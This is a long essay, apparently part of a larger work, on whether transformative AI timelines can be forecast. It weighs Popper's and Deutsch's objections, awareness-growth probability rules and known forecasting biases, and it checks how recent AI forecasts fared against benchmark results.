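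The biologist John Maynard Smith, reviewing the book for the London Review of Books, thought it reasonable to say that no calculator can predict its own future "with certainty". That qualification means the proof doesn't rule out probabilistic predictions. For example, a team whose computer is working out a digit of pi that nobody has ever calculated can't say what the digit is, but it can give each of the ten possibilities a 10% chance and predict quite accurately when the computer will finish. The team can therefore predict when it will learn something without knowing what it will learn.

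### Predicting the wheel

MacIntyre illustrated Popper's point with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). A man in the Stone Age predicts that people will invent the wheel within ten years. When his friend asks what a wheel is, the man describes the rim, the spokes and the axle, and then realizes that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it by describing it.

The story works because describing a wheel comes close to inventing one, though someone still has to build it. The anthropologist David Anthony, quoted in Scientific American's *Why It Took So Long to Invent the Wheel*, calls the wheel-and-axle concept the "stroke of brilliance" but says that making it was also difficult. People didn't build one until around 3500 BC, when they were already casting alloys and digging canals.

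The story works much less well for inventions that people can describe by their function. In 1800, anyone could have understood a prediction that people would eventually fly across the Atlantic in a day, and making it would not have required inventing the aeroplane. "AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks" also describes an invention by its function. Researchers have been able to describe roughly what they wanted since the 1950s, but they have never been able to work out how to build it from the description alone.

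### A date without a design

Deutsch's favourite example is energy. In the podcast interview *Against Bayesianism*, he told Walker that someone forecasting energy production in 1900 would have left out nuclear power, because physicists had only just discovered radioactivity and did not know it could be a source of energy. Even a forecaster who knew that nuclear power was coming would have gone wrong, because he could not have foreseen an environmental movement that opposed it. He might have predicted that nuclear power would replace fossil fuels and prevent global warming.

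The choice of 1900 matters because by 1914 physicists knew that radioactive elements held enormous amounts of energy, so people could think about what would follow if someone released it. That year H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free*, a novel in which scientists learn to release atomic energy in 1933 and armies later drop "atomic bombs". Wells did not know how a chain reaction would work, and his date was a lucky guess. Forecasters of AI are in at least as good a position as Wells, because they know what they are forecasting and companies are spending heavily to bring it about.

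John Lienhard of the University of Houston made an argument similar to Deutsch's in a broadcast about predictions made in 1950. He asked who knew then that Jack Kilby would create a primitive integrated circuit eight years later. He concluded that any prediction is an extrapolation, which can't account for invention.

Kilby's circuit is an awkward example for him, because it led to a very successful extrapolation. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling annually, and predicted that it would keep doing so for another ten years. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Apple's M1 Max had 57 billion in 2021, or about one doubling every two years. Engineers kept up this pace with inventions that Moore could not have described in 1965, such as fin-shaped transistors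 and machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light.

Popper would have answered that Moore had found a trend, and that a trend can stop when the conditions behind it change. This happened to processor clock speeds, which also rose for decades. Around 2000, Intel expected to reach 10 gigahertz within about ten years, but a few years later overheating almost stopped the rise, which nobody could have predicted from the curve alone. Moore's law may have lasted partly because the whole industry planned around it.

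People can predict a rate of discovery without knowing what the discoveries will be. Suppose a field makes one major advance every two years on average, at random times. The chance of at least one in the next five years is 92%. If transformative AI requires three more such advances, the chance that all three arrive within five years is 46%. If it requires six, the chance is 4%.

Popper's argument regains some force here, because it is hard to count missing discoveries without knowing what they are. Two forecasters who agree on the rate of discovery can still give probabilities of 92% and 4% because one thinks a single idea is missing and the other thinks six are. Either might not discover her mistake until the next advance. This uncertainty is a good reason to spread the probability over several counts, and so over a wide range of dates, but it isn't a reason to favour the higher counts.

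A chess player's win can also be predictable when the moves are not. A commenter in the forum discussion *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future* answers Deutsch with this point, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had made before. Anyone who could predict every move of a strong chess program would have to play at least as well as the program, but an ordinary player can be almost sure of losing to it.

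The example shows that we can predict a result without knowing the steps that lead to it. But we know that the program will win because it has beaten so many players under the same rules. We have no comparable record for the remaining steps to superhuman AI, and nobody knows how hard they are. The analogy works much better for goals that resemble ones AI developers have already reached than for goals that need something quite different.

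The effects of an invention are harder to predict than its date. *You can’t predict the future by inventing it* argues that even inventors cannot foresee the long-term impact of successful inventions. This counts against detailed stories of life after superhuman AI, but not against predicting a singularity, which is by definition a change that people can't foresee. Someone who accepts the first two steps of Popper's argument should expect the future to become harder to foresee if knowledge starts to grow faster.

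### Prediction and prophecy

Popper and Deutsch both distinguished legitimate predictions from prophecy, but by different criteria. Popper held that scientific predictions are usually conditional (if one thing happens, then another will). Astronomers can predict an eclipse unconditionally, but only because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive. Human society is none of these, so he argued that predicting eclipses gives no "valid reason for expecting that we can predict revolutions".

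Deutsch thinks a prediction is legitimate if it follows from a good explanation, meaning one that is hard to vary while still explaining what it is meant to explain. Such a prediction may still be wrong. Even a forecast of Mars's orbit assumes that people won't decide to move the planet. We can rely on that forecast because moving Mars would require extreme changes in the human condition, whereas people are already changing the atmosphere.

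Brett Hall, who popularizes Deutsch's philosophy, has used these ideas to criticize *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years, in a series of videos. Other admirers of Deutsch have made the same criticism. In their view, anyone who extrapolates scientific progress is a prophet, however mathematical the method looks, because no model can include ideas that nobody has had. They are unimpressed when forecasters admit that they may be wrong about the timing, since those forecasters still assume that superhuman AI is coming.

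The criticism fits some parts of *AI 2027* better than others. The scenario gives its fictional AI company two breakthroughs in early 2027. One lets the AI reason in a richer internal form than written text, and the other lets it learn more efficiently from its own best work. Researchers had already published versions of both ideas. As Popper would have expected, the scenario could only use ideas that people already had. This part of the scenario will be wrong if the real breakthroughs are different.

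The dates don't depend on those two guesses. They come from estimates of how fast AI was improving and how much it would speed up its own development, and a different pair of breakthroughs could produce the same speed-up. Judging whether these estimates were good requires checking the record of recent forecasts, not just logic.

Popper wanted predictions to be conditional, with a scientific law connecting the condition to the outcome. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are conditional, since they assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, but they rely on trends rather than a scientific law.

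The project's explanation of why progress should accelerate is that AI takes over more and more of the work of improving AI. A more useful criticism, by Deutsch's standard, is that this explanation is easy to vary. In 2026 the group could fit it to a median several years away, and then to one much closer, by changing its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research. A believer in a slow transition could fit it to a date decades away. The size of the speed-up is therefore the quantity to watch, and until someone has measured it well, the explanation gives little support to any particular date.

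Deutsch accepts some predictions that come with dates. In the same interview he praised a book in which the dissident Andrei Amalrik predicted that the Soviet Union would collapse around 1984. Critics had vilified Amalrik, but Deutsch reckoned he was "only five years out". Deutsch thought the forecast deserved credit because Amalrik had explained why the Soviet system could not last.

This forecast gave a date, even though the society's future depended on what people would learn and decide. Amalrik expected a war with China to bring the regime down, and no such war happened. If he deserves credit for getting the collapse roughly right despite being wrong about the cause, then giving a date for transformative AI without knowing the steps doesn't by itself make a forecast prophecy. The forecaster still needs good reasons, and one success among many forgotten forecasts proves little about how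 often such reasoning works.

Another way to handle the problem is to predict what will happen but not when. According to Jordan's *Philosophy and Ideology* (1963), the Bolshevik theorist Nikolai Bukharin held that Marxists could predict the direction of social change but not its timing, because they didn't know how fast society moved. A prediction with no date is much safer to make, because there is no date by which it must come true. Someone who says that superhuman AI is inevitable but refuses to say anything about when has the same protection. A distribution over dates is a bolder claim and gives critics more to test.

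### Whether the argument rules out probabilities

Popper's proof does not rule out giving an event a 30% chance. Popper himself developed a theory of probability for single events, in which a tossed coin has a "propensity" of one half to land heads, as Maynard Smith explains. That probability is legitimate even though nobody can predict the toss. A sceptic needs a further argument to rule out probabilities for discoveries.

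Deutsch thinks probabilities make sense only when they come from a good explanation. Astronomers can calculate the chance that a rock from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth in the next thousand years, because they understand how such rocks move. They can't do the same for objects from the far edge of the solar system or from other stars. When Walker mentioned Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, Deutsch rejected using such numbers to set priorities.

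He is right that a coin's 50% and a forecaster's 30% have different support. The 50% is backed by a long record of coin tosses, which the coin's symmetry explains. The 30% may rest on a few trends and a judgement about what is missing, and another careful person might say 10%. Writing both as single percentages can hide this difference, and a range of probabilities expresses it better.

But people have to make decisions before they have good explanations. Suppose a government can pay for a precaution that is worthwhile only if superhuman AI has at least a 10% chance of arriving within five years. Even if the government refuses to estimate the chance, it must either pay, acting as though the chance is at least 10%, or not pay, acting as though it is lower. Deutsch advises people to act on the best available explanation. That is sensible when one explanation is clearly better than its rivals,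 but there are still several plausible explanations of when superhuman AI will arrive.

Deutsch has also found it hard to avoid forecasts in his own work. Walker reminded him of a passage in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* about people achieving immortality within the next few lifetimes. Deutsch replied that if he had said people would solve the problem within a certain number of years, he had been prophesying and should not have put it that way. He considered it acceptable if he had only conjectured about what he personally expected. Most AI forecasters could describe their timelines as conjectures too, but they would also say how strongly they expect them to be right, which Deutsch would not do.

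### The same argument against late dates

Popper's second step, that nobody can foresee discoveries, also rules out foreseeing that they won't happen. A person who is 95% sure that superhuman AI won't arrive before the end of 2050 is making a strong claim about future knowledge. Her forecast implies that the chance of someone finding whatever is missing averages only about 0.2% a year for twenty-four years. Popper's step supports her claim no more than it supports an enthusiast's claim about 2028.

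In fact, his argument should apply more strongly to her. As McDonough notes, an economist may predict the effects of a stimulus over the next few years with some confidence, but not over fifty or a hundred. A longer period leaves more time for unexpected discoveries, so anyone who takes Popper seriously should be especially wary of confident descriptions of the 2050s, including those in which life goes on much as before.

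The usual examples of Popper's argument also include forecasters who expected too little, such as Malthus, who underestimated what people would learn. But these examples don't show that surprises generally bring technology forward. The unexpected opposition to nuclear power held it back. Similarly, researchers might discover that some AI ability needs far more computing power than anyone thinks, or governments might find a workable way to halt AI training. In the discussion of Deutsch's talk, a commenter asks how anyone can know that a way of predicting is biased in a particular direction if the future is unknowable. People who discount early dates face the same difficulty as Deutsch in answering that question.

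Some of Deutsch's followers ignore this symmetry. They say that forecasting the growth of knowledge is impossible in principle, and then forecast that AI will remain a powerful tool, that it won't cause lasting unemployment and that there will be no singularity. These may be good guesses, but they are also predictions about the growth of knowledge, so they need the kind of support that these followers say nobody can have.

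Forecasts also affect what they describe. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx, learn about the weaknesses of their system and change it in time to avoid a revolution. Policymakers and AI companies can also respond to AI forecasts. A frightening forecast may lead a government to slow development, and an exciting one may attract the money that makes it come true. Forecasters can try to allow for this, but they can't do so exactly, and here too transformative AI may arrive sooner or later than they predict.

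### Whether language models can create knowledge

Some followers of Deutsch argue that language models only recombine what is in their training data, rather than creating new explanations as people do. They think making a model bigger will not change this, so human-level AI will need a breakthrough in understanding how people create knowledge. If they are right, forecasters cannot predict when human-level AI will arrive by extrapolating the progress of language models.

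Unlike mere uncertainty, this claim can justify a later date, because it implies that something specific is missing. But it doesn't determine how much later, since a philosophical breakthrough that nobody can foresee might come next year.

Results from 2026 refuted the strongest form of the claim. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. That month, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams also published a refutation of two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain basic problems. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which they simplified and strengthened.

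None of these proofs was in any training data, because nobody had found them. Like most human proofs, they can be called recombinations of known ideas. The models also did more than fill in details for human mathematicians. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast new method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, which computer scientists had sought for decades. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

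Deutsch's followers can reply that a proof is not an explanatory theory. Mathematicians had already stated these problems, the rules of logic were fixed, and anyone could check whether an answer was correct. Charles Darwin had none of these advantages. He had to see that the variety of living things needed a new kind of explanation, and then think of natural selection, which did not follow from any set of observations. A system that is very good at finding proofs might therefore be very bad at creating explanatory theories.

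The difference is real, but it doesn't show that the models created no knowledge. A theorem follows from its axioms whether or not anyone has proved it. If that meant a proof wasn't new knowledge, human mathematicians would never have created any either. The proofs are clearly new by MacIntyre's test, because nobody could have set one out in advance without finding it. The refutation by Alman and Vassilevska Williams even fits Popper's picture of progress, in which people put forward conjectures and then look for errors in them, although here a machine found the error in the human conjectures.

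The OpenAI results also show how someone can predict discoveries without knowing their content. The model made progress on about 9% of the problems it received. Someone who gave it another 4,000 of similar difficulty could reasonably expect a few hundred more results, but not say which problems it would solve or how. The estimate would be useless for very different problems.

The mathematical results still leave Deutsch's followers a narrower claim, because in none of them did a model notice a problem that nobody had posed and propose a new theory about the natural world that then survived serious tests. A singularity may or may not require this. Much of AI research consists of trying changes and measuring whether a system improves, which is more like the mathematics than like Darwin's work. But if progress at some point depends on a new theory of how minds work, success at proving theorems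 may be a poor guide to how soon a machine will find one.

Popper complained that Marxists kept adding new assumptions to rescue their theory from failed predictions. Some people who once said that language models could not create anything new now say that the models cannot create explanatory theories. These critics can avoid the same complaint by saying in advance what a model would have to do to prove them wrong.

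## What follows when the range of imagined possibilities grows

The third premise of the argument for discounting is that ideas of what is possible keep changing, so today's list of outcomes is probably incomplete. That is hard to dispute, but its effect on the case for an early singularity depends on whether the missing possibilities are obstacles to a singularity or other ways for one to happen.

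### Clarke's two failures

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke collected cases of experts who had wrongly declared something impossible. He called some of them failures of nerve, in which the experts had all the facts they needed but would not accept where those facts led. For example, the astronomer Simon Newcomb claimed to have proved that flight was impossible when the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print.

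A failure of imagination occurs when the vital facts are still undiscovered and the forecaster does not admit that they might exist. The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that people could never learn the chemistry of the stars. Within half a century of his death, astronomers were spending most of their time studying it with the spectroscope, which identifies substances by their light. Clarke did not blame Comte, because he thought nobody could have imagined the spectroscope.

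Clarke blamed Newcomb for a lack of courage, which is less convincing, because a physicist who refuses to examine a perpetual motion machine may look just as stubborn and still be right. It is more useful to check whether a critic's calculation leaves out facts that others have already published. Someone who dismisses an early singularity fails this test if they haven't looked at recent measurements of AI progress, but not if they have studied them and expect progress to level off.

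These cases also involve different kinds of possibility. An event is logically possible if it involves no contradiction, physically possible if the laws of nature allow it, and technically possible if people have the means to bring it about. Whether anyone has imagined it is a separate matter. X-rays were physically possible long before anyone imagined them. Charles Babbage imagined a programmable computer in the nineteenth century, but by Clarke's account nobody could yet make the parts precisely enough. Inventors imagined perpetual motion for centuries before physicists showed that the laws of nature forbid it. The range of things people take seriously can therefore also shrink.

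Even a physically possible event may be very unlikely on the available evidence. Clarke imagines telling a scientist in 1890 about two pieces of metal that do nothing when held apart but, when brought together suddenly, release as much energy as ten thousand tons of burning coal. The scientist would have called this magic and could have explained that no known source held anything like enough energy. He would have been wrong about uranium 235, but he would have been right to reject almost any other claim of that sort on the same grounds. Clarke's collection leaves out the marvels that experts dismissed and that never arrived.

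Being open to a possibility also doesn't help much in predicting its date. In the thirteenth century, the friar Roger Bacon described ships without rowers, carriages without animals and a flying machine. Clarke remarks that all of it has come true, but the flying machine took more than six hundred years and didn't flap its wings as Bacon had expected. Clarke's own predictions were too early. In a talk from about 1970, he said that "ultra-intelligent machines" would probably exist by 2001. He also thought that within a few decades people could breed a cleverer animal, perhaps from the chimpanzee, to do the housework.

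### Theories that nobody has thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford uses past surprises to make a general argument about science in the encyclopedia entry *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. Scientists accept the best theory they have, but the same evidence may equally support another theory that nobody has proposed yet. Later evidence may decide between the two, but by then there will probably be further rivals that nobody has conceived. Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly been in this position, and so are probably in it now. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives.

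Philip Kitcher, another philosopher, responds to worries about rival theories that nobody has produced by saying "give us a rival explanation". Scientists can then judge whether it threatens their confidence. This is sensible advice for researchers, who cannot test a theory that does not exist, but a forecaster has to allow for the rival before anyone finds it.

Dellsén argues in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals* that the chance that a theory has an undiscovered rival depends on how the scientific community is organised and how much time has passed since the theory appeared. By that standard, explanations of AI progress need a large allowance for undiscovered rivals because, although many able people work on them, detailed models of how AI speeds up its own development are only a few years old.

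A better theory need not overturn a forecast, though. Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's, yet astronomers had been predicting eclipses correctly with Newton's for two centuries. Newton's theory goes badly wrong only in conditions far from any that people had tested, such as very strong gravity. A better theory of AI progress might likewise leave forecasts for the next few months almost unchanged. But it could greatly change forecasts of a full intelligence explosion, which nobody has observed, making that event look either closer or further away.

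### Reserving probability for "none of the above"

Probabilities add up to one only if they cover every possibility. In a discussion published in 1962, the statistician George Barnard objected that nobody can list all the hypotheses that might explain a set of data. The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested in 1970 that people complete their lists with a "catch-all" hypothesis, meaning "none of the above".

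*New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) describes a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. If the kitchen takes the required precautions, each dish has a 1% chance of infection. If it doesn't, the chance is 20%. All five tests are positive. If the inspector began by thinking the two cases equally likely, by Bayes' rule she should now be more than 99.9999% sure that the kitchen isn't taking the precautions.

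Then it occurs to her that her test strips may be contaminated, in which case every test would be positive. If she had given contamination a 1% chance at the start, she would now give it 98%. She could have suspected that her list was incomplete, because five positive results had only a 0.03% chance even in a bad kitchen. METR's estimate of November 2026 was a weaker sign of the same problem, because the AI Futures Project's model had made that estimate very unlikely.

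It is hard to say how much probability the catch-all should get. Shimony suggested not giving it a number. A forecaster who follows him can say that one outcome on her list is four times as likely as another, but not that it has an 80% chance. The philosopher John Earman considered letting each new theory take its starting probability from the catch-all, while the older theories keep theirs. He was dissatisfied with this, partly because later theories would start with less and less probability simply because they came later. If the catch-all holds 20% and each new theory takes half of what is left, the first starts at 10% and the fourth at 1.25%.

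### When a new possibility comes to mind

A forecaster who has set aside no probability for unforeseen possibilities needs a way to add them later. Ordinary Bayesian learning can rule possibilities out, but it cannot raise a probability that starts at zero. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2013) propose a rule for cases in which the list of possibilities grows. One of their examples is Columbus, who could allow for shipwreck or for having to turn back, but not for a continent he had never heard of.

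Under their rule, the new possibility takes probability from the old ones in proportion to their size. If A and B are two old possibilities that exclude each other, P is the probability before the discovery and P⁺ the probability after it, then

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.20 to a singularity by 2035 and 0.80 to no singularity by then. She then thinks of a new possibility and assigns it 0.25. The two older possibilities now share the remaining 0.75, so they fall to 0.15 and 0.60. The second is still four times as likely as the first.

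The new possibility might be another route to a singularity, such as thousands of specialised AI systems that together transform research, although none can do everything a person can. The total probability of a singularity then rises to 0.40. If the new possibility is an obstacle, such as an effective international limit on AI training, the total stays at 0.15.

Many possibilities could make a near-term singularity either more or less likely. A war over chip factories might cut off the supply of hardware, or it might push governments into a crash programme. If a share r of the new possibility leads to a singularity by 2035, the total probability of a singularity by then is 0.15 + 0.25r.

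| New possibility | Share that leads to a singularity (r) | Total probability of a singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Another route | 100% | 0.40 |
| Equally likely to help or prevent one | 50% | 0.275 |
| As favourable as the old possibilities | 20% | 0.20 |
| Obstacle | 0% | 0.15 |

Her earlier estimate was 20%, so it rises if the new possibility, a war, has more than a 20% chance of leading to a singularity. Someone who started at 80% would lower their estimate after considering the same war if its chance of leading to a singularity were below 80%.

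### When the old ratios should change

Steele and Stefánsson object in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that a new possibility can also be evidence about the old ones. In one of their examples, a man's partner says she has to work late, but he sees her enter his best friend's house. He concludes that they are having an affair. Then someone points out that they may be planning his surprise party. He had already considered that they might just be warm friends, and he now thinks this is more likely, relative to an affair, than he did before. It is not irrational for him to change the ratio between these two old possibilities.

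The same could happen to the forecaster in the illustration. Perhaps she expected no singularity mainly because established companies are slow to adopt new technology. If she then thinks of new companies run almost entirely by AI, she has found another route to a singularity and weakened her old reason for doubt, so she should not keep the ratio at four to one.

Steele and Stefánsson also have doubts about the catch-all. To define "everything else", a person seems to need some grasp of the whole set of possibilities, a grasp she lacks. They accept that people can give probabilities to vague propositions, but they don't accept that rationality requires everyone to keep a catch-all.

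Another objection bears on the figure of 0.40. *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (Mahtani, 2021) describes two cases that have the same form but need different answers. In the first, a guest hears singing from the shower in a flat shared by a landlord and his tenant, Bob, and thinks each is equally likely to be the singer. When it occurs to her that there may be another tenant, she should think it more likely than before that the singer is a tenant. In the second, an onlooker watching a fair coin toss believes that the tails side always shows a lion, then realises that some coins show Stonehenge instead. He should still give tails a 50% chance, but divide it between the lion and Stonehenge.

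Whether a new route to a singularity should raise a forecast of 0.20 depends on how the forecaster arrived at that number. If she added up the probabilities of the routes she could picture, a further route adds to the total. If she used a base rate, as Davidson did, she never relied on a list of routes, and the new one may only account for part of the 0.20. The same applies to obstacles. A sceptic who says 2% because he can't see how a singularity would happen should therefore raise his estimate when someone shows him a credible way. An enthusiast who says 95% because she can't see what would stop it should likewise lower hers when someone shows her a credible obstacle.

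Mahtani thinks people have attitudes even to possibilities they have never consciously considered. A first-time visitor to what looks like shared housing would be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant, while an old friend of the household would be astonished. Similarly, a forecaster can ask herself how surprised she would be if a singularity came by a route she had never considered. *Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos 2024) responds to Mahtani's cases by having the forecaster first work out how the new possibility fits among the old ones and then give it a probability.

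### Detailed stories and vague remainders

People tend to overrate a possibility when it is described in detail. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on professional forecasters at a conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland that year and the break would follow. The second group's typical estimate was about three times as high, although an invasion followed by a break cannot be more likely than a break alone. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy.

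Tversky and Derek Koehler later proposed support theory, which holds that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Listing the parts of an event brings more evidence to mind, so the judged probability rises. In one of their studies, students put the chance that a randomly chosen death had natural causes at 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. Economists have also modeled this effect formally. Karni and Vierø describe a model by David Ahn and Haluk Ergin in which the parts of an event can have a higher total probability than the event had before anyone divided it.

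A month-by-month story such as *AI 2027* can therefore make an early singularity seem more likely than it is, even though each added detail makes the story less probable. A long list of possible delays, from chip shortages to regulation, can do the same for a late one. Philip Tetlock reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that imagining many scenarios led experts to give probabilities that added up to well over 100%, and that the effect was strongest among the flexible thinkers who usually forecast best.

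People assign too little probability to possibilities that are left off a list. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed one group a list of reasons why a car might fail to start, and the group gave 8% to "all other problems". Another group saw the list without several major causes, including faults in the ignition and the starting system. Their figure for "all other problems" should have been 47%, but it was only 14%. Experienced mechanics made much the same mistake.

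A reader who has seen only accounts of how a singularity could happen will probably overestimate its chance, and one who has seen only lists of obstacles will probably underestimate it. Readers can reduce both errors by describing the two sides in equal detail, reserving some probability for causes nobody has listed, and making sure the probabilities add up to 100%.

### Ngo's case for a special kind of uncertainty

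The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks people should report their ignorance of unimagined developments separately. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023), he calls this ignorance Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, meaning the flaws and gaps in people's models of the world that they can't account for directly. He imagines someone two hundred years ago trying to predict whether physics will be the fastest-moving science in 2023. Even if that person considered every science he knew or could imagine, he would have missed computer science.

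Ngo suggests giving answers as "X% true, Y% false, Z% Knightian uncertainty". If the forecaster in the illustration had set aside 25% before knowing what it was for, she would have reported 15% for a singularity by 2035, 60% against and 25% unknown. Ngo would base the size of the unknown part on how long the forecaster has studied the subject and how many of her predictions have come true, since she can't use her model to measure what it leaves out.

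He admits that people, himself included, often add the unknown part to "false" when they think the burden of proof is on the other side, and he calls this unprincipled. People do the same thing when they treat ignorance as a reason to discount a singularity, which makes the forecaster's answer 15%. If the burden of proof were on those who expect no singularity, the same step would make it 40%.

Ngo's immediate concern was a kind of argument about whether AI will kill everyone, in which one person gives a probability of 90%, the other replies that nobody can predict such things, and they never discuss the reasons. Ngo therefore advises people to say that they see very few plausible ways for humanity to survive. A listener can examine that claim regardless of what she thinks about unknowns.

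Several people who replied to Ngo doubted that this uncertainty is special. One preferred to call it model error and pointed out that Ngo quantifies it like any other uncertainty. Another argued that doubting a model is reassuring only if the fallback estimate is reassuring. A third recommended naming the conditions under which a model would fail, such as AI research proving too expensive to run in parallel. But forecasters can name only the failures they can imagine. The idea of AI improving itself might be the wrong way to think about the subject, just as "how heavy is phlogiston?" was the wrong question about fire.

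Sceptics were also asked to explain why AI in particular can't be predicted. Physics explains why nobody can predict a pinball's path beyond a certain number of bounces, and an argument that AI is unpredictable would have to be about as specific. It would still leave open how far people could steer AI, since a skilled pinball player can keep the ball in play by watching where it goes and repeatedly correcting.

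### What past surprises favour

Computer science made the answer to Ngo's question "no". The question was about one particular science, so every science that nobody had imagined counted towards "no". If someone in 1823 had instead asked whether any science in 2023 would be advancing faster than all the sciences of his own day, computer science would have counted towards "yes".

Predictions of a singularity can be specific or broad. One specific prediction is that language models will automate AI research in 2027 and cause a singularity by 2029. Most surprises would count against it because it describes a single path. The broad prediction that AI will somehow change human life beyond what people can foresee leaves the path open, so some surprises would help make it true. That advantage comes partly from vagueness, so anyone who makes the broad prediction should say in advance what would prove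 it wrong.

Unimagined discoveries also take time to have an effect. Scientists split uranium at the end of 1938 and had a working reactor within four years, but Clarke thought that without the war the reactor might have taken most of a century. A forecast for the next two or three years therefore needs a smaller allowance for such discoveries than a forecast for 2050, unless AI greatly shortens the time between discovery and use.

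Past surprises are a reason to stay open both to a singularity and to outcomes that nobody has imagined. They count against a sceptic who puts the chance of a singularity near zero because he can't picture one, and against an enthusiast who is almost certain of one particular path. They count just as much against anyone confident that life will go on much as it does now. Someone whose estimate is already moderate has a reason to leave some probability for outcomes she hasn't thought of, but she can't tell whether a missing possibility should raise or lower her estimate until she has some idea of what it is.

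## How recent forecasts of AI progress have fared

Since 2020, forecasters have made many predictions about AI that give both a number and a date, and enough of those dates have passed to check which way the forecasters erred. Most underestimated AI's performance on standard tests and AI companies' revenue. They predicted AI's effects on the rest of the world more accurately, or overestimated them. This pattern differs from that of early AI researchers, whose best-known predictions mostly gave dates that were too early, but it comes from only a few years of unusually fast progress.

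### Test scores

In the summer and autumn of 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, 169 superforecasters and subject specialists took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI actually achieved.

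| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The superforecasters were clearly too cautious, but their four misses are not four separate pieces of evidence for this, because the same general improvement in language models lay behind all four outcomes. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply a chance of about 1 in 30,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' forecasts a chance of about 1 in 500. If the other three were certain to happen whenever the least likely one did, the superforecasters' chance for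 all four would be 2.3%.

AI researchers made similar mistakes that summer. Katja Grace asked 740 of them when AI would reach 32 milestones. About a year later, Alexander checked their answers in *Through a Glass Darkly*. AI had reached nine of the milestones, all earlier than the median researcher had expected. ChatGPT reached five of those three months after the survey, although the researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years.

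The count of nine early milestones and none late overstates how wrong the forecasts were. The earliest median date for any of the 32 milestones was 2024, so anything AI had achieved by 2023 was bound to count as early. But the researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so soon, which is stronger evidence of error. If they had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 would have come that early. Even without the three milestones that AI had already reached before the survey began, there were at least five.

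Grace had asked the same questions in 2016. The forecast dates that had passed by 2023 showed no consistent bias, but some later ones have since proved far off. The median researcher in 2016 expected AI to prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals in 2066, and AI was doing so by 2026. The typical milestone's predicted date moved three years later between the two surveys, which were six years apart. Alexander suspects that many respondents name a wait that sounds reasonable whenever they are asked. This habit causes little error while progress is slow, but large errors once progress speeds up.

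Hardly anyone foresaw the progress in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. Todd, who reports the survey, says AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

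People who forecast only a year ahead came much closer. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the website AI Digest about how AI would do that year. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Test | Starting score | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
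| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30% too low, and those made after it were about 10% too high. On Cybench, some respondents didn't extrapolate the earlier scores, and many thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish evidence that their models could hack.

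The following year's forecasts were soon out of date. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most forecasters expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert on its LEAP panel expected AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The survey closed on 20 December 2025, and soon afterwards OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. But the set has only fifteen problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, and a reader pointed out that earlier models had already solved three between them, so some of the jump was noise.

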